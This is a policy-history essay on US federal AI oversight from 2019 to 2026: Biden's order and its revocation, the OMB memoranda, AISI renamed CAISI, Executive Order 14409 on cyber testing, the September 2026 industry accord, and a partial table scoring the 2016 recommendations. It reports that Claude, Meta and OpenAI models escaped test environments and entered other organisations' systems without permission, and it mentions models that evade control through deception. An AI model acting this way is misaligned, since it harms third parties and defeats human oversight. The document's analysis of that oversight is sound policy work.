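Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 12% of the agencies covered by Trump's 2019 order had published the regulatory plans it called for, whereas 86% of large agencies had submitted the plans, or statements about their use of AI, that OMB's 2024 memorandum required. The 12% is based on the earlier study's estimate of which agencies the order covered. With the official list that GAO later obtained, it would be 21%, still far below the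 86% under Biden.

Stanford HAI credits the order's clearer tasks, named officials and reporting rules, and thinks criticism of the earlier record also helped. White House attention probably mattered too. Axios reported that Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, convened the White House AI Council on the day of the 90-day announcement.

The most important rule for frontier models was one of the hardest to check. Raimondo said in January 2024 that the department was using a survey to make companies report each time they trained a new large language model, along with their safety data. The White House counted this as done, but Stanford HAI rated it "in progress", partly because the department hadn't disclosed which companies had to comply. The government had good security reasons to keep the reports secret, but its reasons for withholding the companies' names are less clear. Without those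 names, nobody outside government could tell whether the rule was working.

### Why so much rested on one order

The Senate held nine forums with experts and produced a roadmap, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, found that most AI bills had support from both parties. Members disagreed about how to regulate, what to fund and which problem to take up first, and the think tank sees this as part of the reason Biden turned to the agencies. The agencies could use only the powers they already had, so a law from 1950 became the basis for regulating frontier models.

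The weakness of this approach was well known. Trump had promised to cancel the order on his first day, and the Republican platform also promised to cancel it. In mid-2024 Brookings called AI policy "particularly vulnerable" to a second Trump presidency. It thought the most significant loss would be the reporting rules for model developers and cloud companies, which were among the few binding ways to find out what the developers were doing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had also identified the use of the Defense Production Act as a likely target, but expected other parts of the order, such as standards for identifying AI-generated content, to have a better chance of surviving.

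Both expected some continuity, especially in the controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Brookings also thought that a Trump administration would stay interested in extreme dangers such as biological weapons but pay less attention to civil rights, and that it might like the voluntary commitments because they were not enforceable. In that case, the commitments would outlast the binding rules.

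After the election, the American Action Forum wrote that executive orders were "inherently impermanent" and that the 2023 order would need strong legislation behind it to last. Congress passed none before Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Other commentators, whose views Box summarizes, had thought that much of the work already done under the order could be hard to reverse.

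## 2025: What was revoked and what stayed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), formally Executive Order 14148, revoked 78 orders and memoranda. It lists the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank, with no explanation of what was wrong with it.

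Three days later, Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set out the procedure for dealing with everything agencies had done under Biden's order. It describes Biden's order as already "revoked", and in March 2025 the White House notified Congress that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it. Trump later mistakenly credited 14179 with the revocation in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order aimed mainly at state AI laws.

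### What ended and what went under review

The revocation cancelled any instructions that agencies had not finished carrying out. The most important was the reporting duty for frontier models. The Commerce Department had never finalized its rule on quarterly reports, so the duty rested on Biden's order and the surveys the department sent out under it. The Defense Production Act is still law, and the department might have had the power to keep requesting the information, but it was no longer under a presidential order to do so. Executive Order 14179 did not replace the duty. The plan that could have made NIST's risk framework compulsory for power companies and other critical infrastructure also lost its mandate.

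Some related measures were legally separate and continued. Biden's order had amended a 2015 Obama order declaring a national emergency over malicious hacking, and Trump told Congress that this emergency remained in effect. Biden had also signed an order on AI infrastructure six days before leaving office. It wasn't on the list of 78 and, according to notes in the U.S. Code, lasted until July 23, 2025.

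Agencies' finished work needed a different procedure. Executive Order 14148 had told two White House policy councils to review actions taken under all 78 documents. Executive Order 14179 gave AI a review of its own:

1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser examine every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order.
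2. They identify any that conflict with the new policy of enhancing America's "global AI dominance", or that might get in its way.
3. Agency heads suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allows, or propose to do so.
4. Where this takes time, agencies grant every exemption available in the meantime.

The test was broad, because officials could describe almost any requirement as an obstacle to dominance. But they had to apply it to each action separately, and any action they didn't object to stayed in place. The order set no deadline for the review and didn't require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders can't easily tell how much agencies dropped.

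It did give OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda on using and buying AI, and the three advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. OMB was ten days late, so for more than ten weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, agencies still had to follow the main memorandum that carried it out.

A review could not undo everything agencies had done. Companies had already filed reports on their models, and the AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 and published its findings. Even if NIST withdrew a guideline, companies could keep using their copies. But all of this knowledge was about the models of 2024, and it would go out of date quickly without new reports and tests.

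### The two OMB memoranda

Under Biden, OMB director Shalanda Young set the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in the memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). Vought replaced that memorandum on April 3, 2025.

| Subject | Young, March 2024 | Vought, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One in every agency within 60 days | Kept; slightly lower minimum rank in smaller agencies |
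| AI boards in large agencies | Deputy secretary chairs; at least two meetings a year | Kept; no minimum number of meetings |
| Public inventories of AI uses | Every year, plus totals for uses left off the list | Every year; no requirement for those totals |
| Plans for complying | Every two years until 2036 | Same |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
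| Minimum practices | Nine for all such uses; six more where rights are at stake | Seven |
| Deadline for the practices | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Pilot projects | Encouraged as a last stage of testing | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them; public summary | Same |

Vought kept most of the administrative structure, partly because Congress had required the compliance plans and inventories by statute. Young had based the chief AI officer post on Biden's order, so Vought could have dropped it when Trump revoked that order. He kept the post and cited Trump's 2020 and 2025 orders as its basis instead.

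Vought cut the number of practices from fifteen to seven partly by combining several of them. For example, an independent reviewer still has to examine a high-impact system, but now does so as part of the impact assessment. Agencies must still test a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and keep humans responsible for it. If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency has to stop using it.

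The people affected by agencies' decisions lost the most. Suppose an agency uses AI to help decide who gets disability benefits, and it turns down an applicant. Young's memorandum required the agency to check whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, to tell the applicant that AI had led to the refusal, and, where practicable, to let people opt for a human alternative. Vought's memorandum contains none of these requirements. The applicant should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but someone who doesn't know that AI was involved is less likely to ask for a review.

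Vought kept some protection against discrimination. Agencies must watch for possible violations of civil rights law, and their impact assessments must describe how they plan to deal with risks such as unlawful discrimination. But the memorandum no longer requires agencies to compare how a statistical system treats different groups, and discrimination is difficult to detect without that comparison. Notice and a human alternative, two of the five principles in Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had been binding on agencies for only a few months.

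Vought also made it easier to exempt a system from the safeguards entirely. Both memoranda list sensitive purposes, such as medical diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects. Young presumed that a system needed safeguards if it would "control or significantly influence" one of the listed decisions. Only the chief AI officer could overrule that presumption, after a documented risk assessment. Under Vought's memorandum, the presumption applies only if the system's output is a "principal basis" for the decision, and any "appropriate" official can overrule it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. Vought's list omits election infrastructure and industrial emissions, which were on Young's. Brookings noted that it also omits the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

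Young encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask for red-team test results, a provision that bears directly on frontier models. Vought's memorandum has no equivalent, though it encourages agencies to test AI products in real-world conditions after buying them. Brookings found that his companion memorandum on purchasing kept most of the Biden-era principles but pressed agencies more strongly to buy American AI.

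The White House (2025) presented the two memos as a cure for "unnecessary bureaucracy", while Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change. Brookings was right about the offices and procedures, but it understates what people affected by the decisions lost. It also describes public disclosure of waivers as new in 2025, though Young had already required it.

### How the arrangements have worked since

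*From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a Brookings study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), examines the council that brings together agencies' chief AI officers. It describes Biden's approach as "governance-led adoption", in which agencies could use AI once they had procedures for controlling it, and Trump's as "adoption-led governance", in which the procedures remain but officials are expected to keep them from causing delays.

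This is a fair reading of the two memoranda, but the study's evidence about council members is weaker. Denford and colleagues compared 17 members of Biden's council with nine members of Trump's, and reported that 89% of Trump's members and 19% of Biden's had previously worked in government. But they classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining the council, and Trump's by the job they hold now. Nearly everyone on a council of government officials currently works for the government, so the comparison is very weak evidence about whom each president chose.

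Vought told OMB to convene the council within 90 days, by early July 2025, with the chief AI officers of all the large agencies as members. In June 2026 Denford and colleagues could identify only nine members, and they described the council as still in the early stages of organization. Their list comes from a commercial directory and public profiles, so it may be incomplete.

Meanwhile, agencies were buying far more AI. The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from $4.6 billion in 2024 to $91.8 billion in 2026, and the number of contracts rose from 961 to 1,743. Most of this growth was in the area least visible to the public. The Defense Department accounted for about $90 billion of the 2026 figure, and it doesn't have to list its individual uses of AI. Vought's memorandum, like Young's, also excludes national security systems.

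Denford and colleagues expect risk management to matter less in practice than it did under Biden, but they infer this from official documents, members' careers and spending. They didn't check whether agencies were following the seven minimum practices, although the deadline had passed almost three months earlier.

### From AISI to CAISI

The January 2025 revocation did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, but much of its work supported tasks in the cancelled order. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

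In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed under the pretext of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This described the institute poorly, since it had no power to regulate anyone.

The tasks Lutnick gave the renamed center were much closer to its old ones than his language suggests. It would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also keep helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards. Lutnick announced no cuts or new posts and didn't name a director.

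Three of the tasks reflected the new administration's priorities. CAISI was to assess AI systems from rival countries, including for possible hidden backdoors, and to follow the state of international competition in AI. It was also to represent the United States abroad in opposing what Lutnick called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which a safety institute would have had little reason to do.

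Lutnick also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had listed similar dangers, along with models that evade human control through deception. Lutnick's "such as" means CAISI could still study loss of control, but someone would first have to argue that the risk was demonstrable, which is harder before an accident has happened.

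Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The center was still testing the most advanced American and foreign models in January 2026, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and it made new agreements with companies later that year.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

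MacKenzie has the better case on tests of biological and cyber capabilities, because the testing continued and remained voluntary. Carvao's reading fits the rest of the mission better. "Converted" is a reasonable label for the institution as a whole, as long as it doesn't obscure that CAISI still did the work AISI was best known for.

### The AI Action Plan

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on July 23, 2025. It assigned the renamed center a good deal of work, which was some reassurance that Lutnick's announcement wasn't a first step toward closing it.

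The plan accepts that the most capable models could soon create new dangers to national security. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the section on evaluating those risks first among the parts he welcomed, but said the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan calls for CAISI to work with frontier developers on these evaluations and for NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruiting experts (Cybersecurity Dive), but neither measure revived the compulsory reports.

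The White House also wanted more people to be able to test AI. It asked NIST to publish guidance so that agencies could run their own evaluations, and it asked CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. It wanted regulators to explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. NIST's consortium of companies and researchers, which the Biden administration had set up alongside AISI, would continue to develop ways of measuring AI.

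The plan acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI risky to use where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes that DARPA, CAISI and the National Science Foundation work on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them more robust. Dario Amodei and Jason Matheny would have recognized much of this agenda from the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop, but the argument for it was now mainly that better control would let the government use more AI.

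CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers, and to publish its evaluations as appropriate. Under the plan, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and others were also to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects that might affect national security. This closely matches Recommendation 11, that the government should monitor AI in other countries, and the plan names the offices that should do the work.

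The plan's instruction to NIST was more political: remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. Such edits could affect which harms an organization thinks to look for, but they wouldn't change the framework's method of finding, measuring and managing risks.

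### The money for CAISI

Lutnick and the action plan had given CAISI more work, and in January 2026 Congress decided how much money the center would have. The spending bill that covers NIST passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that accompanied it: "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI.

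The wording makes the $55 million a minimum and the $10 million a maximum, so NIST could follow the instructions and still spend less than $10 million on CAISI. The $10 million is probably part of the $55 million, which is how members of the House read it in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

These sums appear in an explanatory statement, not in the law itself, but NIST couldn't treat them as suggestions. A clause in the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same weight as a House-Senate conference report in allocating the money. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies also needed approval from the appropriations committees before cutting any programme named in the statement. This gave CAISI some protection that AISI's original setup had lacked, but only until the fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026.

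Few people involved thought the money was enough. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Kratsios, the OSTP director, had told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who was sponsoring a bill to establish the center in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. Kratsios's view is more telling than Obernolte's because he speaks for an administration that wanted to cut NIST as a whole, while Obernolte was promoting his own bill. Even the $27 million the administration later requested for CAISI in fiscal 2027 is only about a quarter of Obernolte's figure. The center also has to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the companies whose models it tests.

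### Revoked and renamed

Trump revoked the requirement that AI companies report to the government, but kept the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, under a new name. On paper, AISI was more vulnerable, because it existed only through a commerce secretary's announcement, while a president had ordered the reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950. But the reporting requirement had few defenders in the new administration, and conservatives had attacked its legal basis from the start. AISI cost little, imposed nothing on unwilling companies, and could be used to evaluate Chinese models. Brookings had predicted much of this in mid-2024.

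The difference between voluntary testing and required reporting matters most when a company doesn't want to cooperate. In 2024 a company that refused to let AISI test its next large model still had to tell the Commerce Department that it was training the model and share the results of its own safety tests. By the middle of 2025 a company could refuse testing by CAISI and no longer had to report to the department. On this point federal policy had returned to Recommendation 12, which relied on industry to keep the government informed, except that the government now had an office that could test models when companies agreed.

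## 2026: Federal testing of frontier models returns

In May 2026 the Trump administration began to consider checking frontier models before release, after more than a year of criticizing Biden's safety policies as too burdensome. The White House was discussing an executive order to bring officials and companies together to work out how to do this, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026).

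### Why the White House changed its mind

The immediate reason was Mythos, a new Anthropic model that could find flaws in software and exploit them. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair weaknesses, but attackers can use it too, and repairs take time. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House might set up a process in which future models would be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". A company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so Hassett was describing something much stricter than anything Biden had imposed.

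Mythos also fitted the administration's existing position better than most AI dangers would have. In 2025 Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and listed cybersecurity first. Officials could take up testing on cybersecurity grounds without conceding anything to people who worried about superintelligence. Goldman found that they justified it mainly by immediate threats to national security.

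Security officials had more say in the new policy than in the old one. In 2025, Trump had assigned the review of Biden's AI policies to three White House advisers, including his special adviser for AI and crypto. His June 2026 order put the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the work on frontier models and gave the AI and crypto adviser no role.

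David Sacks, the administration's best-known opponent of AI regulation, had left that post by early May. His departure may have made the change easier, but it probably doesn't explain much, since *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) still called him a Trump AI adviser in late September. Mythos is the better explanation, because Hassett named it as the reason at the time.

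### CAISI's agreements

While the White House was debating an order, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. CAISI also reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. So testing had never stopped, but in May more companies joined and the White House took an interest.

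The center's leadership was in some disorder at the time. The new head, Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, lost the job after a few days, and unnamed officials told reporters that they hadn't known about his appointment. At the end of April the administration replaced him with Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term.

The administration had labelled Anthropic, Burns's former employer, a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Anthropic was challenging the label in court at the time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, worried that the administration would use evaluations as a political tool. The dispute makes that worry more plausible, though it doesn't show that CAISI's tests were biased.

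Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit, objected on technical grounds. His organization had identified 23 security risks inside frontier models that only the companies could manage, and he wanted regulators to be able to look inside the models. Rob van der Veer, another security specialist, supported testing but warned that models will remain fragile no matter how much testing they undergo. He thought engineers should assume a model can fail and design the surrounding systems accordingly.

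### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after a postponement in May. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by criticizing the "bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden administration. It then gives agencies 60 days to design a process for frontier models, which works like this:

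1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A company with a model in development can ask the government whether it is covered. The NSA's director has the final word, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
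3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

Every step is voluntary for companies, and the order rules out using the process to create a licence or permit for new models. Less than four weeks after Hassett's comparison with the FDA, the administration had settled for a much weaker process.

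Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. News reports often described the period as a preview before public release, which would presumably come later still. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could offer the government a week and stay within the terms.

The trusted partners are the most original part of the scheme. The 2016 report asked for warnings of milestones, and Biden's order required companies to report test results, but neither included a plan for what should happen after a warning. Trump's order includes one for a single kind of danger. When a model is very good at hacking, the people who run important systems can use it before others do. This works only if they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model.

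To support this plan, the order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, which companies could join voluntarily, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and help distribute fixes. It directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures are close to Recommendation 22 from 2016, that agencies should account for how AI and cybersecurity affect each other.

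The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

### How it differs from Biden's reporting duty

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Commerce set a better test | Those that reach a threshold on a classified cyber benchmark |
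| What companies do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access to the model |
| Who is in charge | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director makes the determination |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, among others | Cyberattacks |
| When it applies | From the planning of the training run | Once there is a model to test |
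| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's process has two advantages over Biden's reporting requirement. Government experts can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it. Benchmarks also measure dangerous abilities directly, while computing power is only a crude proxy for them.

Under Biden's order, the government learned that a large model was coming, whereas under Trump's it may learn of a model to test only when the company chooses to tell it. The Congressional Research Service said dangerous models could escape proper review if major companies declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the time was too short.

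The criteria already exclude any model that is not good at hacking, even one that could deceive the people overseeing it or help an amateur make a biological weapon. CAISI can test for these dangers under its own agreements, but the order gives companies no new reason to allow such tests.

Observers disagreed about how much the order changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated it as a break with the administration's past. The Congressional Research Service thought it broadly continued the government's reliance on voluntary tests and partnerships. Cameron is right about the administration's attitude, since in 2025 it had presented frontier oversight mainly as a threat to innovation, but the Congressional Research Service describes the legal position better, because companies had no more obligations after June 2 than before.

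By July 9, however, the administration had gone beyond requests and required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the order. The suspension could push companies to cooperate early to avoid a worse outcome later. It could also make them reluctant to show the government a model that is good at hacking, since the government might then make them withdraw it.

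### The NSA's role and what was left to NIST

In 2024 the government's main testers of frontier models worked at NIST, a civilian agency that publishes most of its work. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlighted the choice of an intelligence agency to make the final determination.

NIST still has a part in the process. The officials whom the lead agencies must consult on the benchmark and the voluntary framework include the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the secretary as assisting with the benchmark. But the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST on whether a model is covered, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

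In practice, this leaves two channels for testing. The NSA leads classified tests of hacking ability, while CAISI keeps its agreements with companies and its unclassified work on other threats, including biological and chemical weapons. A company could deal with both, and the order does not specify how the NSA and CAISI should share results.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which employs some of the government's best hackers and knows about attacks it can't discuss with outsiders. Some secrecy is also necessary, because a published hacking test would help attackers and let companies train their models to do well on it.

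However, outsiders can't check the NSA's judgement. The agency also breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it has reasons unrelated to public safety to want early access to a powerful hacking model. In addition, the Congressional Research Service warned that a government store of sensitive details about models and software flaws would itself attract attackers.

Three days after the order, Trump issued a related memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The 2016 research plan had called for the same qualities. The memorandum applies them to the systems these agencies use, not to everything companies release.

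### A framework nobody could read

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that companies would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of the framework's contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

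The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

The White House could have explained how a company applies, how long a typical review takes and which companies had agreed to take part without revealing any test questions, so the need to protect the benchmark doesn't justify all of this secrecy. In 2024, the Commerce Department also would not name the companies that had to report under Biden's order. Outsiders knew even less in 2026, because Biden had at least published the rules.

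The White House is the only source for the claim that agencies met the August deadline. The framework may be working well, but nobody outside the process could tell whether the government had previewed any model under it.

### The September accord

The summer's break-ins increased the pressure on the White House to act publicly. On September 29 Trump met technology executives there and announced a voluntary safety agreement, which he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

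Accounts differ on how many people signed. Trump spoke of a large group of AI leaders, and the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) counted nearly two dozen at lunch, but most of the guests didn't sign. Six did so for their companies, namely Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed, "as president" in his words, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, which brought the total to seven.

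The document also goes by two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both describe the same text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

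1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
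4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts, where one group does the work, another checks it, and outside auditors and the board check both. The arrangement is weaker for AI because AI has no equivalent of the agreed rules that define correct accounts. An auditor can confirm that an AI company's controls work as intended, but those controls may still be inadequate.

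The first layer does address what went wrong over the summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. A promise to test models before release and a government preview shortly before release both offer little protection against a model that does harm during the tests. Controls that begin in training could help, if they work.

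Reactions to the accord depended largely on whether people trusted the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' race. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start".

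### The pledges of 2023 and 2026

Trump's accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden had announced in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both.

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other first signers | Amazon, Inflection, Microsoft | Nvidia, xAI; Trump also signed |
| Testing | Insiders and outsiders test models before release | Controls during training and deployment; outsiders assess the controls |
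| Dangers | Biological and cyber risks; research on discrimination | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack on their own |
| Checks inside the company | No specific structure | A separate checking team and a board committee |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Regular meetings among companies on standards |
| Telling the public | Publish what systems can and can't do | Not among the four layers |
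| Protecting model weights | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Enforcement | None | None; the signers accept that laws may make sense later |

The row on discrimination draws on *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly*, The Verge's report from the time.

The 2026 accord is better than the 2023 promises on how a company should organize itself. In 2023 the companies promised certain results but did not specify who inside each company would be responsible for them. The accord gives board members a defined job, which would make it harder for them to say after an accident that nobody had told them about a problem.

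The accord is weaker on reporting outside the company. All four layers report to the company's own board, and none reports to the government. An outside auditor who knows about a serious problem has no duty under the accord to warn CAISI, the NSA or the public. The companies could still inform the government through their testing agreements or the June framework, but those are also voluntary.

Trump promised more supervision than the text provides. He told reporters that he would name someone in the coming days to oversee the agreement, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Even without legal powers, an energetic overseer could make a difference by asking to see the audits and complaining publicly if a company refused. But Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" the technology, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order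 and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them. A company could therefore sign the accord without changing much. The accord still has some value, because a second promise, made to a president of the other party, makes it harder to treat the first as a concession to Biden.

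### "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. Agencies therefore still have to follow statutes such as the AI in Government Act, whatever they call the systems.

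The order's request for a definition could have a more practical effect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, or until November 28, to draft a legal definition. Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress did so, the wording would matter a great deal, because the existing definition of AI was loose enough to confuse agencies when they made their inventories.

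The new name also reuses a word from the older debate about future systems far more capable than people. If an agency uses that word for a program that sorts benefit claims, it will need another word to discuss those systems.

### China, consumer protection and Congress

The week before the accord, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. That danger is more realistic once AI agents have broken into systems nobody told them to enter. Trump played down the agreement, telling reporters he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

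The Federal Trade Commission's general power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices might give the September accord some force that its text doesn't provide. If a company advertises independent audits and doesn't carry them out, the commission could argue that the company has deceived its customers. The commission can't use this power to require audits just because they would be a good idea.

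In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. Their committees could demand the unpublished framework, ask the NSA how many models it has examined and find out whether companies have appointed their auditors. Passing a law will be harder, because Trump can veto it. But Trump and the six companies have already signed a statement that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which a committee can use as a starting point for a bill.

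## The 23 recommendations, one by one

By December 2026, federal agencies and others had carried out seven of the 23 recommendations and partly carried out ten. Four had reappeared in new policy instruments, and two seem to have led to nothing.

Each label in the table describes what became of the thing the 2016 report asked for. Where a second label is defensible, it follows "or". The evidence that later action came from the 2016 work is strong where a later document cites that work, moderate where the same office or programme continued, and weak where there is little beyond resemblance.

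| No. | Subject | Outcome by December 2026 | What carried it | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI for public benefit | Partly carried out, or carried out | Institutions' own decisions | Weak |
| 2 | Open data | Partly carried out, or carried out | OPEN Government Data Act; 2019 order | Weak |
| 3 | Agencies' capacity to use AI | Carried out, or partly | AI in Government Act; OMB memoranda | Weak |
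| 4 | Community of practice | Carried out | NSTC working group, from 2018 | Strong |
| 5 | Technical experts in rule-making | Partly carried out | Agencies' own hiring | Weak |
| 6 | Hiring and staff exchange | Partly carried out | Orders of 2020 and 2023; NSPM-11 | Weak |
| 7 | Transport data | Partly carried out | Crash-reporting order of 2021 | Weak |
| 8 | Automated air traffic management | Partly carried out | NASA research; appropriations | Weak |
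| 9 | Rules for automated vehicles and drones | Carried out, or partly | Transportation Department guidance | Moderate |
| 10 | Monitoring milestones | Reinvented, or abandoned | CAISI's tests; an advisory committee | Weak |
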